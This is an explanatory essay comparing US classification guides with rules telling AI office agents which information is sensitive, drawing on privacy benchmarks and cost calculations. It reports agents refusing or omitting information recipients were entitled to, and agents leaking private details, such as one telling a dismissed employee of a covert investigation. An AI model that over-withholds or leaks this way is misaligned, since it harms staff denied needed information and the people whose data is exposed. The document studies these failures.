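# Teaching AI agents which information is sensitive: lessons from security classification guides

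## What a classification guide is, and why AI agents pose a similar problem

A security classification guide is a table in which an authorised official of the United States government lists specific items of information and states whether each one needs protection, at what level, why, and for how long. The guide for a new radar might have separate rows for its range, the date of its first test and the name of its manufacturer. Engineers, contractors and clerks who write about the radar look up the relevant rows and mark their documents to match. They do not have to work out for themselves what an adversary could do with the range, and two people writing about it separately should arrive at the same marking.

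Organisations that use AI agents now face a similar task. An AI agent is a language model that reads data and acts through tools, for example by searching files and sending messages. An agent with access to a company's mail comes across salaries, diagnoses, unsigned contracts and lunch plans, and it has to decide which of these it may include in each message it writes. It needs rules that it can apply thousands of times without asking. A table of such rules for an AI agent can be called a sensitivity guide. Federal agencies have been writing, teaching and auditing classification guides for decades, and their records show where such tables tend to fail when people apply them. Only tests of agents can show whether language models fail in the same places.

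### Three levels of damage

Presidents have set the rules for most US secrecy by executive order, with little legislation behind them. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), names nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the most notable exception. The current order is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It defines three levels by the harm to national security that one could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who picks the level must be able to identify or describe that damage. Unless a statute provides otherwise, agencies may not use any other term for classified information.

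Those adjectives are open to interpretation. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), the military's manual for officials who decide what to classify, tries to make them more precise with examples. Confidential fits a loss that stops an organisation from performing one or more of its primary functions, and Secret fits a loss that stops a significant proportion of them. Disruption of foreign relations also points to Secret, while loss of life or armed aggression against the United States or its allies points to Top Secret. Officials still disagree. Harper complains that the State Department will approve a document for release and the CIA will then insist that it stay secret.

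Controlled unclassified information ranks below the three classification levels. It does not meet the national security standard, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to safeguard it or limit how they share it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives examples that include information involving privacy, proprietary business interests and law enforcement investigations. The office, which is part of the National Archives, oversees both this category and the three levels. According to its report, agencies used to protect such material with ad hoc markings, which led to inconsistent handling and hindered legitimate sharing. Most of what an AI agent doing office work reads, such as personnel records, prices and a supplier's drawings, would belong in this category if a federal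 agency held it, and very little would qualify even as Confidential.

### Few decide, many apply

Original classification is the first decision that an item needs protection. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials designated by the President may make this decision or delegate the power in writing to other officials. Derivative classification happens when someone paraphrases, restates or summarises classified information in a new document and marks that document to match the source or the guide. Photocopying does not count. Derivative classification requires no special appointment, and people with a security clearance can generally do it.

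A guide connects the two. The Department of Defense defines it as a record of original decisions for use in derivative classification. Suppose the officer in charge of the radar decides that the date of the first test is Secret until the test has taken place. She enters the decision in the guide, which an official with authority at that level must approve personally and in writing. A contractor who later puts the date on a budget slide finds its row in the guide and marks the slide Secret. If he thinks the date is harmless, he can challenge the decision through a formal procedure, but the White House order obliges him to respect it until someone changes it. Defense Department guides also list unclassified items, so the same table shows him what he can discuss freely.

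Sometimes a guide has no row for a piece of information. Under the order, a person without original classification authority who produces something that seems to need classifying protects it provisionally and sends it to the agency with the authority and relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Derivative classification decisions far outnumber original ones. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*, which has the last government-wide counts, lists 58,501 original decisions and over 49 million derivative ones for fiscal year 2017.

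| Level | Original decisions | Derivative decisions (agency estimates) | Derivative per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,398 | 9,615,440 | about 6,900 |
| Secret | 48,056 | 36,115,335 | about 750 |
| Confidential | 9,047 | 3,710,737 | about 410 |
| All levels | 58,501 | 49,441,512 | about 845 |

The last column is only a rough guide to how often people apply each decision. Much of the derivative work in 2017 must have applied decisions from earlier years, and the ratio varies from year to year. In 2016, agencies made about a third fewer original decisions than in 2017 and somewhat more derivative ones, so the ratio was nearer 1,400 to one. The derivative figures are also estimates, which the Information Security Oversight Office found increasingly hard to verify. It has since stopped publishing government-wide counts, and Harper says this is because the agencies' data were too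 poor and inconsistent to use. These problems leave little doubt about the order of magnitude.

Clearance holders also outnumber the officials who can classify information originally, by roughly 1,800 to one. Just over 4 million people held clearances at the end of fiscal 2016, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported from a government document, while 2,215 officials could classify originally that year. By the end of the 2017 review, the agencies had 2,154 active guides in total. If a row in any of these guides is vague or mistaken, people who never met its author can repeat the problem in hundreds of documents.

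### An office agent with one rule

Suppose a manufacturer with 300 employees installs an office agent that reads mail, calendars and personnel files and drafts messages for the staff. Management gives it one rule, which is not to share confidential information. If every employee asks for ten drafts a day, the agent has to apply that rule 3,000 times a day. Management hasn't told it what counts as confidential, whereas in the federal classification system "Confidential" is a defined level and guides list the items that carry it.

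The agent does have other sources of guidance, the earliest of which is its training. A model learns from its training text that people treat medical details differently from the canteen menu, and developers can reinforce the lesson. *Loyal Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that face an opponent trying to extract information, describes how Lan and colleagues taught a model norms about disclosure through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Using a small set of artificial examples, they substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without hurting the model's performance on its tasks. General training had not been enough to prevent such disclosure. *Loyal Agents* also cites ConfAIde, a 2024 test in which GPT-4 revealed private information in unsuitable contexts 39% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer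 models still leak private information.

The developer may also publish a policy on how its models should behave, including how they should treat private data. Its staff write that policy for all their customers, so they can ask for care with medical details in general, but they don't know who at this manufacturer may see the absence list.

The deploying organisation's own instructions come next. The model receives them before any user's request, and the manufacturer's single rule is an instruction of this kind. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested a similarly basic privacy instruction on six models. The share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. This suggests that a one-sentence policy does little to prevent leaks, but it does not show that more detailed instructions, such as a table of named items, would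 also fail.

Users' requests add some guidance, but users rarely specify what to leave out. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a class of tests with requests like "summarise my list" and "send the open tabs", where the agent must infer how much the user meant to share. An agent can fail such tests by sending everything it has.

The last source is labels on files, which is the closest to federal practice. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, a system that attaches confidentiality labels to the data an agent handles and uses them to control where the data may go. Labels help only where someone has applied them, and most ordinary office mail has none. A label on a whole personnel file also does not distinguish the employee's start date from his diagnosis.

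None of these sources contains a decision by a responsible person at the manufacturer that sick-leave dates may go only to payroll. The federal contractor can look up a row in the classification guide, but the office agent has to make what amounts to an original classification decision every time it drafts a message. It has no authority to make that decision and usually leaves no record of it. It also has nothing like the 30-day referral, unless the company builds in a way for it to stop and ask.

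### Leaks and over-withholding

Suppose a machinist at the manufacturer is away for chemotherapy. His supervisor asks the agent to tell the team who will cover Thursday's shift, and the payroll clerk asks it for the dates of his sick leave. The team needs to know that he is away, but not why. If the agent mentions the treatment in its message to the team, that is a leak, a disclosure of information to someone who should not receive it. If the agent refuses to give the clerk the dates, which she needs, because health matters are confidential, it makes the opposite error, over-withholding, which means refusing or omitting information that the recipient should have received. The clerk then gets the machinist's pay wrong, or she opens the personnel file herself and finds the diagnosis.

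The manufacturer's rule warns the agent about only one of these errors, while the White House order covers both. Under the order, officials face sanctions if they knowingly, wilfully or negligently disclose properly classified information, or if they classify information in violation of the order. Critics still find a lot of over-classification, which raises doubts about how well agencies have enforced the second provision.

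Leaks are easy to overlook because an agent often completes its task even when it leaks information, so checking the result may not reveal the leak. In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues ran an agent on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, through 39 sequences of office and household tasks, 240 steps in all. They found 87 privacy failures, 67 of them on steps where the agent completed the task. In one case, the agent was scheduling a termination meeting and told the person being dismissed that there was a covert investigation and a plan to revoke credentials.

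The same researchers built a much larger test, PrivacyBench, with 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Every sensitive fact in it has a hidden list of the people who may know it. The researchers left out labels such as "confidential", so an agent has to infer from the mail and notes who may know what. Without special defences, the six models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks without a leak. For whole sequences, where a single leak counts as failure, the range was 13.0% to 52.9%. That is close to what compounding would produce, since a model that passes 89.5% of tasks has about a 51% chance of passing six in a row. An agent that usually avoids leaks on a single message can therefore be almost certain to leak something in a week. These percentages are not forecasts for an ordinary office, because language models wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and the researchers planted traps,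 such as protected facts inside items that the agent had to forward.

Over-withholding is harder to measure because omissions are harder to notice than leaks. PrivacyBench measures it indirectly. Every task can be solved without a leak, so an agent that refuses out of caution scores lower on usefulness. The undefended models averaged between 0.846 and 0.970 on usefulness, which suggests that in this test they erred far more by sharing too much than by sharing too little. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) set out to study disclosure and refusal together. They had language models play two people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders gave the information to rightful recipients who needed it, but also to people who weren't entitled to it. A score for helpfulness alone would have missed these leaks,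 and a company will miss such leaks too if it tests its agent only with reasonable questions on behalf of the right people.

### Privacy as a matter of who tells whom

The payroll clerk should have the machinist's sick-leave dates, but a curious colleague should not. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, not on whether the information is secret. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information may pass). In the payroll case, the sender is the agent acting for the company, the recipient is the clerk, the data subject is the machinist, the type of information is dates of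 absence, and the transmission principle is that the clerk uses the dates to calculate pay. Changing one parameter, such as the recipient, may change whether the flow is appropriate.

This helps identify where an agent went wrong. In one class of tests in *Capable but Careless*, the request is vague and the agent has to supply the transmission principle itself. A second class tests the type of information by placing a prohibited item next to the wanted one on the screen, such as a neighbouring calendar entry, so that the agent may pick up both. A third keeps the content fixed and changes the recipient. All models receive the same task-relevant information, so a clumsy click or a page that fails to load can't be mistaken for poor discretion. The manufacturer's rule doesn't help with any of these cases, because it doesn't mention a type of information, a recipient or a purpose.

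Researchers who work with contextual integrity tend to doubt that written rules can tell an agent which information is sensitive. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that is fine to share with a close friend, risky to share with a manager and out of place in a conversation about housing. Fixed filters cannot handle such a detail, and users cannot list everything sensitive in advance, so the agent has to reason about how much the recipient needs. Staab and colleagues go further and argue that no rule written in advance can be general enough to cover every combination of circumstances.

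They are surely right about a rule like the manufacturer's, and probably right about any table that aims to be complete. But a classification guide covers only a single system, programme or subject, and a person with authority decides about anything outside it. The manufacturer could likewise write rows for the few dozen items that come up every week, such as sick-leave dates, and let the agent reason about the rest or ask the user. The experiments with basic privacy instructions did not test whether specific rows would do better.

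The federal comparison also has limits that careful drafting cannot remove. Most of what the manufacturer's agent must protect is personal data. A leak hurts an employee rather than the nation, and that employee may have a right to see information that others may not. Nobody at the company holds a clearance, so the agent cannot assume, as a federal official can, that someone has already vetted the recipient. The same model also works for many other organisations, some of which will want the opposite rule for the same kind of information, so the manufacturer has to give the agent its rules in a form that applies only within the company.

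## Setting the threshold for protection without protecting too much

Before the manufacturer writes any rows for its agent, it has to decide how much potential harm from disclosure justifies protecting an item. If it sets the threshold too low, the agent will leave out information people need for their work. Federal officials have had written tests for this for decades and still protect too much.

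### The tests an official must apply

The main test is whether the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that one could expect from disclosure. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, she should also be ready to put that description in writing if someone challenges the decision or requests the document under the Freedom of Information Act. For the radar's range, she could write that an adversary who knew it would keep its aircraft just outside that range. Writing only that the information concerns the radar would not be enough. The manufacturer can likewise ask anyone who proposes a row to describe the harm from disclosure. Nobody could describe the harm in revealing the canteen menu, but a purchasing manager could explain that customers who learned of a supplier's discount would demand lower prices.

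Officials writing a guide must also find out what other people already know. They look up what researchers have openly published at home and abroad, what other countries know but have not published, and how much foreigners know about unpublished American work. They also ask how long they can realistically keep an advantage secret. For personal data, it is more useful for an office agent to check what the particular recipient already knows. The court record of the machinist's divorce may be open to anyone, but the agent still should not mention it in a message about shifts.

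An official with the authority to classify an item must leave it unclassified if she has significant doubt about the need to classify it. Someone without that authority protects a doubtful item provisionally and refers it to an official who can decide. The two rules are compatible because the provisional protection lasts only until the official answers. The manufacturer could adopt both. Its agent would hold back a doubtful item while it asks a manager, and the manager would not add a row for the item if she had significant doubt that it needed protection.

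However much damage the official can describe, she may not classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. A company needs this list as well, because the damage test alone would allow bad rows. For example, a plant manager who wants the agent to keep failed inspections of a machine guard from the people who use the machine could describe real damage to the company, such as a lawsuit.

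### How much over-classification there is

The damage test and the forbidden reasons were already in force in 2004, when a U.S. House subcommittee held a hearing on over-classification. Its chairman, Christopher Shays, asked the witnesses whether the over-classified share of information was closer to 10% or 90%. Carol Haave, responsible for counterintelligence and security at the Defense Department, said she didn't know, then offered "50/50" when Shays pressed her. J. William Leonard, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, put the share at over half. William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, thought that officials usually classified weapons technology correctly but kept it secret for too long, and that they heavily over-classified analysts' conclusions from the start. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists declined to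 guess, and Shays leaned towards 90%.

Haave and Leonard were estimating different things. Haave's half includes documents classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many of those documents would stay classified after a correction. Leonard was talking about information that may well meet the criteria for classification but that he thought officials should have left open, because secrecy did more harm than good. He counted violations of the rules separately and said they were increasing. Neither estimate measures the share of classified information that the government could publish.

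*Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) reports that in fiscal year 2008 Leonard's office examined more than 1,000 actual documents and found the classification questionable in over 25% of them. GAO had questioned a similar share in its 2006 audit of 111 documents. A questionable decision can turn out to be right, so these figures aren't error rates. Leonard's office also found that agencies had not updated 67% of their guides in the past five years, so some staff who over-classified may have been following their guide faithfully.

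None of this evidence tests the rule about doubt. President Clinton's 1995 order contained it, but President Bush removed it in 2003, and the 2009 order restored it. The Office of Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Evaluation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2014) covers the period since then at the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its findings are milder in one respect, because the inspectors found no case in which anyone had used classification to conceal wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment. But fewer than 10% of the 266 intelligence products and letters they reviewed complied fully with the rules. Many of the faults were formal, such as a missing list of sources, but some were over-protection. The inspectors found identical text marked Top Secret in one document and Secret in another, and one product in which the single word "Assumptions"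 had its own Secret marking.

Those inspectors picked their documents by judgement, so their percentages apply only to the items they read. A reliable general rate would need a random sample, and nobody has a complete list to draw one from. GAO said it didn't attempt a random sample because agencies don't have to account for most of their classified records. A general rate would also need someone with the authority to say which decisions were correct. The closest thing is an interagency appeals panel, which by Leonard's recollection overrode the agency at least in part in 60-odd percent of its cases. But people appeal the decisions that look weakest, so that rate can't be extended to the rest. Whether information needs protection also changes with time. Details of a military operation may deserve protection on the day and be harmless a month later, as Haave pointed out, so a later audit will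 find more over-classification than an earlier one.

### Weighing a leak against a wrong refusal

Haave ended her testimony by asking how much risk the government should accept in releasing information that could save lives. She did not answer the question, but a simple calculation shows what the answer would depend on.

Suppose the agent is about to send an item and isn't sure whether the recipient should have it. Let p be the chance that the item is sensitive, meaning that this recipient should not receive it. Let L be the cost of a leak and W the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless item, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing. If the agent shares the item, it causes a leak with probability p, so the expected cost is p × L. If it withholds the item, it makes the opposite mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Withholding is better when

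p × L > (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to p > W / (W + L).

If a leak is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal (L = 9 and W = 1), the threshold is 1/10. The agent should withhold anything with more than a 10% chance of being sensitive, even though most items near that threshold are not sensitive.

W can be large. Shays told the hearing about an inspector general's classified study, which found that about 40% of the military's chemical masks leaked. The Army disputed the finding for six years, and the people who wore the masks didn't know about it. In an office, W is usually the harm from a delay or a mistake, such as paying the machinist the wrong amount. W can exceed L when someone asks for an item in an emergency.

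A 10% threshold looks far more cautious than the federal rule about doubt, partly because the agent decides about one message, while the official who writes a row decides for everyone who will ever apply it. An adversary needs to learn a secret only once, but secrecy does harm each time someone needs the information and can't get it. If 100 people need an item and one leak does all the damage, the row's author should weigh 9 units of harm from a leak against 100 from refusals. The threshold is then 100/109, or about 92%, so she should protect the item only if she is nearly certain that it is sensitive. This reasoning doesn't fully carry over to personal data, because each new colleague who learns of the machinist's illness adds to the harm.

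The formula also shows what happens when the graders who score the agent during training misjudge a harm. Suppose the true harms are still 9 for sharing a sensitive item and 1 for a wrong refusal, but the graders count a wrong refusal as only 0.1. The threshold falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. For an item with a 5% chance of being sensitive, sharing has an expected harm of 0.45 and withholding a true expected harm of 0.95, so the agent should share it. But the graders put the expected harm of withholding at only 0.095, so training will teach the agent to withhold the item. If they ignore wrong refusals altogether, the threshold is zero and the agent does best by withholding anything that has any chance of being sensitive. Graders who look only at whether the agent finished the task make the reverse mistake. They set L, the harm from sharing a sensitive item, to zero, and then no level of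 risk justifies withholding anything.

### Who pays for each mistake

Officials are usually said to over-classify because they are in the same position as the agent with the careless graders. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, made this argument in a 2011 report by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro. They list several pressures to classify, including a culture of secrecy, the wish to hide misconduct and the fear of repercussions for failing to protect something. They found little to discourage over-classification, since classifying a document is easy and nobody holds officials accountable for doing it improperly. In testimony to the Senate, Goitein (2023) said that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while no one has ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying something.

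If she is right, an official's personal W and threshold are both close to zero. This fits Haave's remark that people in military operations tend to "err on the side of caution". It also explains why written tests have done so little, since they describe the harm to the country but don't change the consequences for the official. But the argument is based on the penalties themselves, and nobody has measured how much over-classification they cause and how much comes from haste, old guides or poor instructions. Goitein herself notes that officials often act without clear guidance. The manufacturer could fix vague rows without changing anyone's incentives.

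Reformers have proposed several ways to discourage over-classification. The Brennan Center wanted a short written explanation with every classification action, reasoning that people would classify less often if they had to justify it. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a comment on the center's report, the Federation of American Scientists approved of the plan to begin with a pilot project but doubted that the explanations would work. One practical reason for doubt is that nearly all classification is derivative, so most people could complete the explanation by citing a row in a guide or a source document. An explanation would do more good in the guide itself, where an official has to think about the item for the first time.

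Goitein has also proposed auditing individual classifiers. Anyone who did badly would be audited again every six months, and continued poor results would lead to remedial training, then a note in the personnel file, and finally the loss of classification authority. This is more practical than checking documents at large, because an auditor can judge a person from a few dozen decisions. It could work for the roughly 2,000 officials with original classification authority, but hardly for millions of clearance holders. In The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much*, she combines audits with narrower criteria and revised guides, which would affect derivative classifiers too.

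In the latest proposal, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Harper called on Congress to consider financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and cash awards for staff whose good-faith challenges succeed. Testimony at the 2004 hearing gives some support for focusing on leaders. Leonard and Aftergood both said that agency heads set the tone, and Aftergood recalled that Hazel O'Leary, an energy secretary under Clinton, had pushed through declassification against her own department's resistance. But it is difficult to prove that an agency habitually over-classifies when no one has a reliable rate of over-classification. Harper acknowledges this gap and also wants mandatory audits, which would have to come before the penalties.

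Awards for challenges could start sooner, because each challenge concerns a particular item and needs no overall rate. But they would have to change behaviour a great deal. Staff made 436 formal challenges in fiscal 2008, up from 275 the year before, while agencies had reported creating about 22 million classified records a year between 2000 and 2004. Staff might also seek awards by challenging the easiest targets, such as a stray Secret marking on the word "Assumptions".

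A company has an advantage in setting this threshold because it can adjust how heavily each kind of mistake counts against its agent. The people who configure the agent are harder to change. A manager who expects to be blamed for a leak, but not for a hundred slow answers, has the same reason as a federal official to list too much information as sensitive.

### When sensitive items are rare

Even a well-chosen threshold can make an agent withhold many harmless items if few items are sensitive. Suppose the office agent handles 10,000 items, of which 200 (2%) are sensitive. It catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

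| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Shared | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,170 items the agent withholds, 980, or about 84%, are harmless. Someone who looked only at the withheld items would think the agent was hopeless, although it judged 90% of the harmless items correctly. The federal estimates from Haave and the auditors also describe the share of protected information that didn't need protection. That share is little help in estimating what fraction of harmless documents officials protect, because nobody counts the harmless ones they leave unmarked.

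Of the items the agent flags, 84% are not sensitive. Whether that is too many depends on how bad a leak is compared with a wrong refusal. With L = 9 and W = 1, the agent should withhold any item whose chance of being sensitive is above 10%. A flagged item has a 16% chance (190 out of 1,170), so the agent is right to withhold it. Its ten leaks do 90 units of harm and its 980 wrong refusals do 980, for a total of 1,070. If it shared everything, the 200 leaks would do 1,800.

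The result reverses when secrets are rarer. If only 1% of the items were sensitive, the same agent would incur a cost of 1,035, compared with 900 for sharing everything, so the company would do better to switch the flags off. The break-even point is about 1.2%. An agent that performs well on personnel files may therefore do more harm than good on ordinary mail.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more secrets. If the agent caught 99% of the sensitive items instead of 95%, about 83% of what it withheld would still be harmless. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless items instead of 10%, the harmless share would fall to about 51%. Rows that list harmless items, such as the date of the staff party, could therefore be as useful as rows that list secrets.

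### Leaks and omissions in CI-Work

Applying this to a real agent requires counting both leaks of sensitive information and omissions of information the recipient needs. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for office tasks. It uses 25 scenarios written by hand and 100 generated with a language model, each with a sender, a recipient and a task such as summarising problems in a colleague's code. In a typical scenario, the agent searches simulated mail, chats and calendars and finds four entries that the recipient needs and four that would be inappropriate to send. The sensitive entries are on the same topic as the task, so the agent can't avoid them by ignoring irrelevant material. In the code example, one might be a plan to delay the colleague's promotion.

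A language model then checks which entries appear in the agent's final message. The leakage rate is the share of sensitive entries that the agent disclosed, the violation rate is the share of scenarios in which it disclosed at least one, and the conveyance rate is the share of needed entries that it passed on. The last two columns of the table use these results to calculate the total harm from an agent's mistakes over 100 sensitive and 100 needed entries, with W = 1 and L set to 9 or 1.

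| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance | Cost, L = 9 | Cost, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% | 92 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% | 114 | 18 |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% | 127 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% | 108 | 18 |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% | 245 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% | 210 | 34 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% | 135 | 18 |
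| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% | 98 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% | 102 | 53 |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what recipients needed. It ranks last of the nine models when leaks and omissions carry equal penalties, and third when a leak's penalty is nine times as large. The even split between sensitive and needed entries makes it look better than it would if sensitive entries were rare. With 2 sensitive entries for every 98 needed ones and the same nine-to-one ratio, the total penalty per 100 entries would be about 9 for GPT-5 and 47 for DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from 2024 and 2025 and have newer successors, so the ranking matters less than how much it changes with the penalties.

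Fu and colleagues found that agents that conveyed more of the needed entries also tended to leak more. Across each model's results for each of five kinds of recipient, conveyance had a moderate correlation with leakage (0.40) and with violations (0.39). The relationship seems to depend heavily on two models. For the nine averages in the table, the correlation between conveyance and leakage is about 0.54, but it drops to about 0.13 without the two DeepSeek models. Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 conveyed almost the same share of needed entries, but Grok-3 leaked more than twice as much. Agents differ in how cautious they are, with more caution reducing leaks but withholding more needed entries, and also in how well they distinguish entries they should share from those they should protect.

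An experiment on GPT-5 supports this. The agent leaked more when the user's instruction stressed thoroughness, and its violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed sources to consult without first removing the sensitive ones. The pressure made GPT-5 worse at telling sensitive entries from needed ones. If it had only become less cautious, it should also have conveyed more of the needed entries, but it conveyed slightly fewer.

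Fu and colleagues also tried two defensive prompts on GPT-5. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced leakage of sensitive entries from 11.2% to 9.0%, but it also reduced conveyance of needed entries from 93.0% to 81.0%. If there are equal numbers of sensitive and needed entries, the instruction prevents about 2 leaks for every 12 needed entries it loses, so it is worthwhile only if a leak is more than about five times as harmful as an omission. A prompt that made the agent consider the roles of sender and recipient prevented as many leaks but lost only about 8 needed entries, so it is worthwhile if a leak is about four times as harmful.

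The measurements have some error. Three office workers checked a sample of 25 scenarios and agreed with the labels for 82.5% to 95% of the entries. In a separate check, the judging model mostly erred by missing leaks that people had noticed, so the true leakage rates are probably somewhat higher than measured.

### How PrivacyFlow weighs consequences

In CI-Work the prompts asked for more care or better reasoning, but the agent still had to strike the balance itself. Staab and colleagues built that weighing into a procedure. PrivacyFlow is a defence that makes an agent plan its disclosures before it acts. A planning model rates how sensitive the requested data is, splits the task into steps and lists the smallest pieces of information that each step needs. It records where every piece came from and what each recipient already knows. Then it simulates what the recipients could work out from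 the message, checks whether the flow suits its setting, and compares the remaining risk with the usefulness of the action:

| Remaining risk | Low usefulness | Medium usefulness | High usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Moderate | Block | Ask the user | Ask, or go ahead with limits |
| High, about the user | Block | Block | Ask the user |
| High, about someone else | Block | Block | Block |

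This table is a coarse version of the threshold. The risk in the rows combines p and L, and usefulness stands in for W. Before blocking, the planner tries to lower the risk by leaving a detail out, making it less precise or masking it. The bottom row departs from the formula because W no longer counts and the agent doesn't ask. If the machinist collapses at work and a first-aider asks what medication he takes, an agent that can't tell whether she is allowed to know would have to refuse. Staab and colleagues made this row strict on purpose. In their view, a user who tells the agent to contact someone authorises only the message the task needs, not additional facts about other people. A company might still prefer to add a row for emergencies.

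On PrivacyBench, a set of 986 task sequences built by the same researchers, PrivacyFlow cut the number of steps with a leak by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. In a comparison of all 5,873 Gemini 3.8 Flash steps with and without PrivacyFlow, it prevented leaks in 382 steps and introduced them in 57, a net reduction of 325. It also fixed 73 task failures but caused 240 new ones, a net increase of 167. By these numbers, PrivacyFlow is worth using if a leak is more than about half as harmful as a failed step. For GPT-5.4, the share of steps with a leak fell by 11.7 percentage points, but average usefulness fell by 15.3 points, so a leak would have to be more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a failed step for PrivacyFlow to be worth using.

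Caution explains only part of the lost usefulness. Of Gemini's 240 new failures, 201 came on steps where neither version had leaked anything. In 95 of these, the agent left out details the task needed, and in 16 it refused outright. In another 66, it used wrong details, such as the wrong recipient, which suggests that the long planning process sometimes confused the agent carrying out the plan. Better plans might recover those steps without more leaks.

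Simply telling an agent to preserve privacy can make it less useful without reducing leaks. When Staab and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this instruction, its average usefulness dropped from 0.846 to 0.759, about as much as with PrivacyFlow. The share of steps without a leak stayed at 88%, whereas PrivacyFlow raised it to 96.6%.

Asking the user gives the agent a third choice. If asking carries a loss of C and settles whether the item is sensitive, the agent should ask whenever C is smaller than both p × L and (1 − p) × W. With L = 9, W = 1 and C = 0.3, the agent should ask about items with between a 3% and a 70% chance of being sensitive. With the same L and W, it should never ask if C is more than 0.9.

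The models tested behaved as if C had very different values. With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user on 3.1% of steps and GPT-5.4 on 89.4%. If every step the user approved counts as a success, GPT-5.4 completes 98.2% of sequences without a leak and with at least half the possible usefulness, up from 69.9%. But the user was another language model, which mostly approved what the agent proposed. A real employee who was asked questions at nearly every step would soon stop reading them.

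### Which tests count over-withholding

Few privacy tests for language models measure whether an agent withholds too much. Fu and colleagues compared CI-Work with four earlier tests and found that only CIMemories, a test of assistants that remember facts about their users, also checks whether the model passes on what the recipient needs. By their account, CI-Bench, PrivacyLens and PrivaCI-bench do not, so a model could do well on those three by withholding too much.

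Staab and colleagues describe two more tests, which take opposite approaches. AgentDAM sets tasks on websites and counts any use of the supplied sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. PrivacyAlign had human judges mark both what a response leaked and what it wrongly omitted, and used 3,516 of these annotations to train and grade models. PrivacyBench, which uses an indirect measure, falls between the two.

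These scores don't directly show why something is missing. CI-Work counts a needed entry as lost whether the agent withheld it, overlooked it or never found it, but only withholding calls for a different threshold. The manufacturer can distinguish withholding from the other two causes by running each request twice, once unchanged and once with a note that the recipient is entitled to everything relevant. If the agent gives the payroll clerk the sick-leave dates only when the note is included, it found them both times but withheld them without the note.

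## Writing the entries

Once the manufacturer has decided how much harm justifies protecting an item, someone has to replace the manufacturer's single rule with rows that the agent can look up. The Department of Defense specifies what such rows must contain. It warns that if they lack detail, the people who apply the guide will interpret it themselves, and some will protect too much and others too little.

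### The columns of a federal table

A row for the date of the radar's first test might look like this. The columns follow the Department of Defense's format, and the contents are fictional.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element of information | Date of the first live test, before the test takes place |
| Classification | Secret |
| Reason | 1.4(a): military plans, weapons systems or operations |
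| Declassification date | Completion of the test or 1 June 2030, whichever is sooner |
| Dissemination controls | No release to foreign nationals |
| Controlled unclassified information | (blank, because the item is classified) |
| Remarks | For other tests at the same site, see the site's own guide |

An element of information is one specific item that has its own ruling in the guide. Most of the author's work is wording each element so that strangers will read it the same way. To find the items, the author can go through the checklist in the Department's manual, which lists just over 100 kinds of data, from miss distance to stocks of spare parts. The manufacturer could start from the requests that staff sent the agent last month. The Department also wants authors to consult likely users during drafting, who can point out wording they would misread.

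The reason column holds one of the eight categories listed in the White House order. The category proves that the official was allowed to classify the item, but a contractor who reads "1.4(a)" can't tell from it what would go wrong if the date got out.

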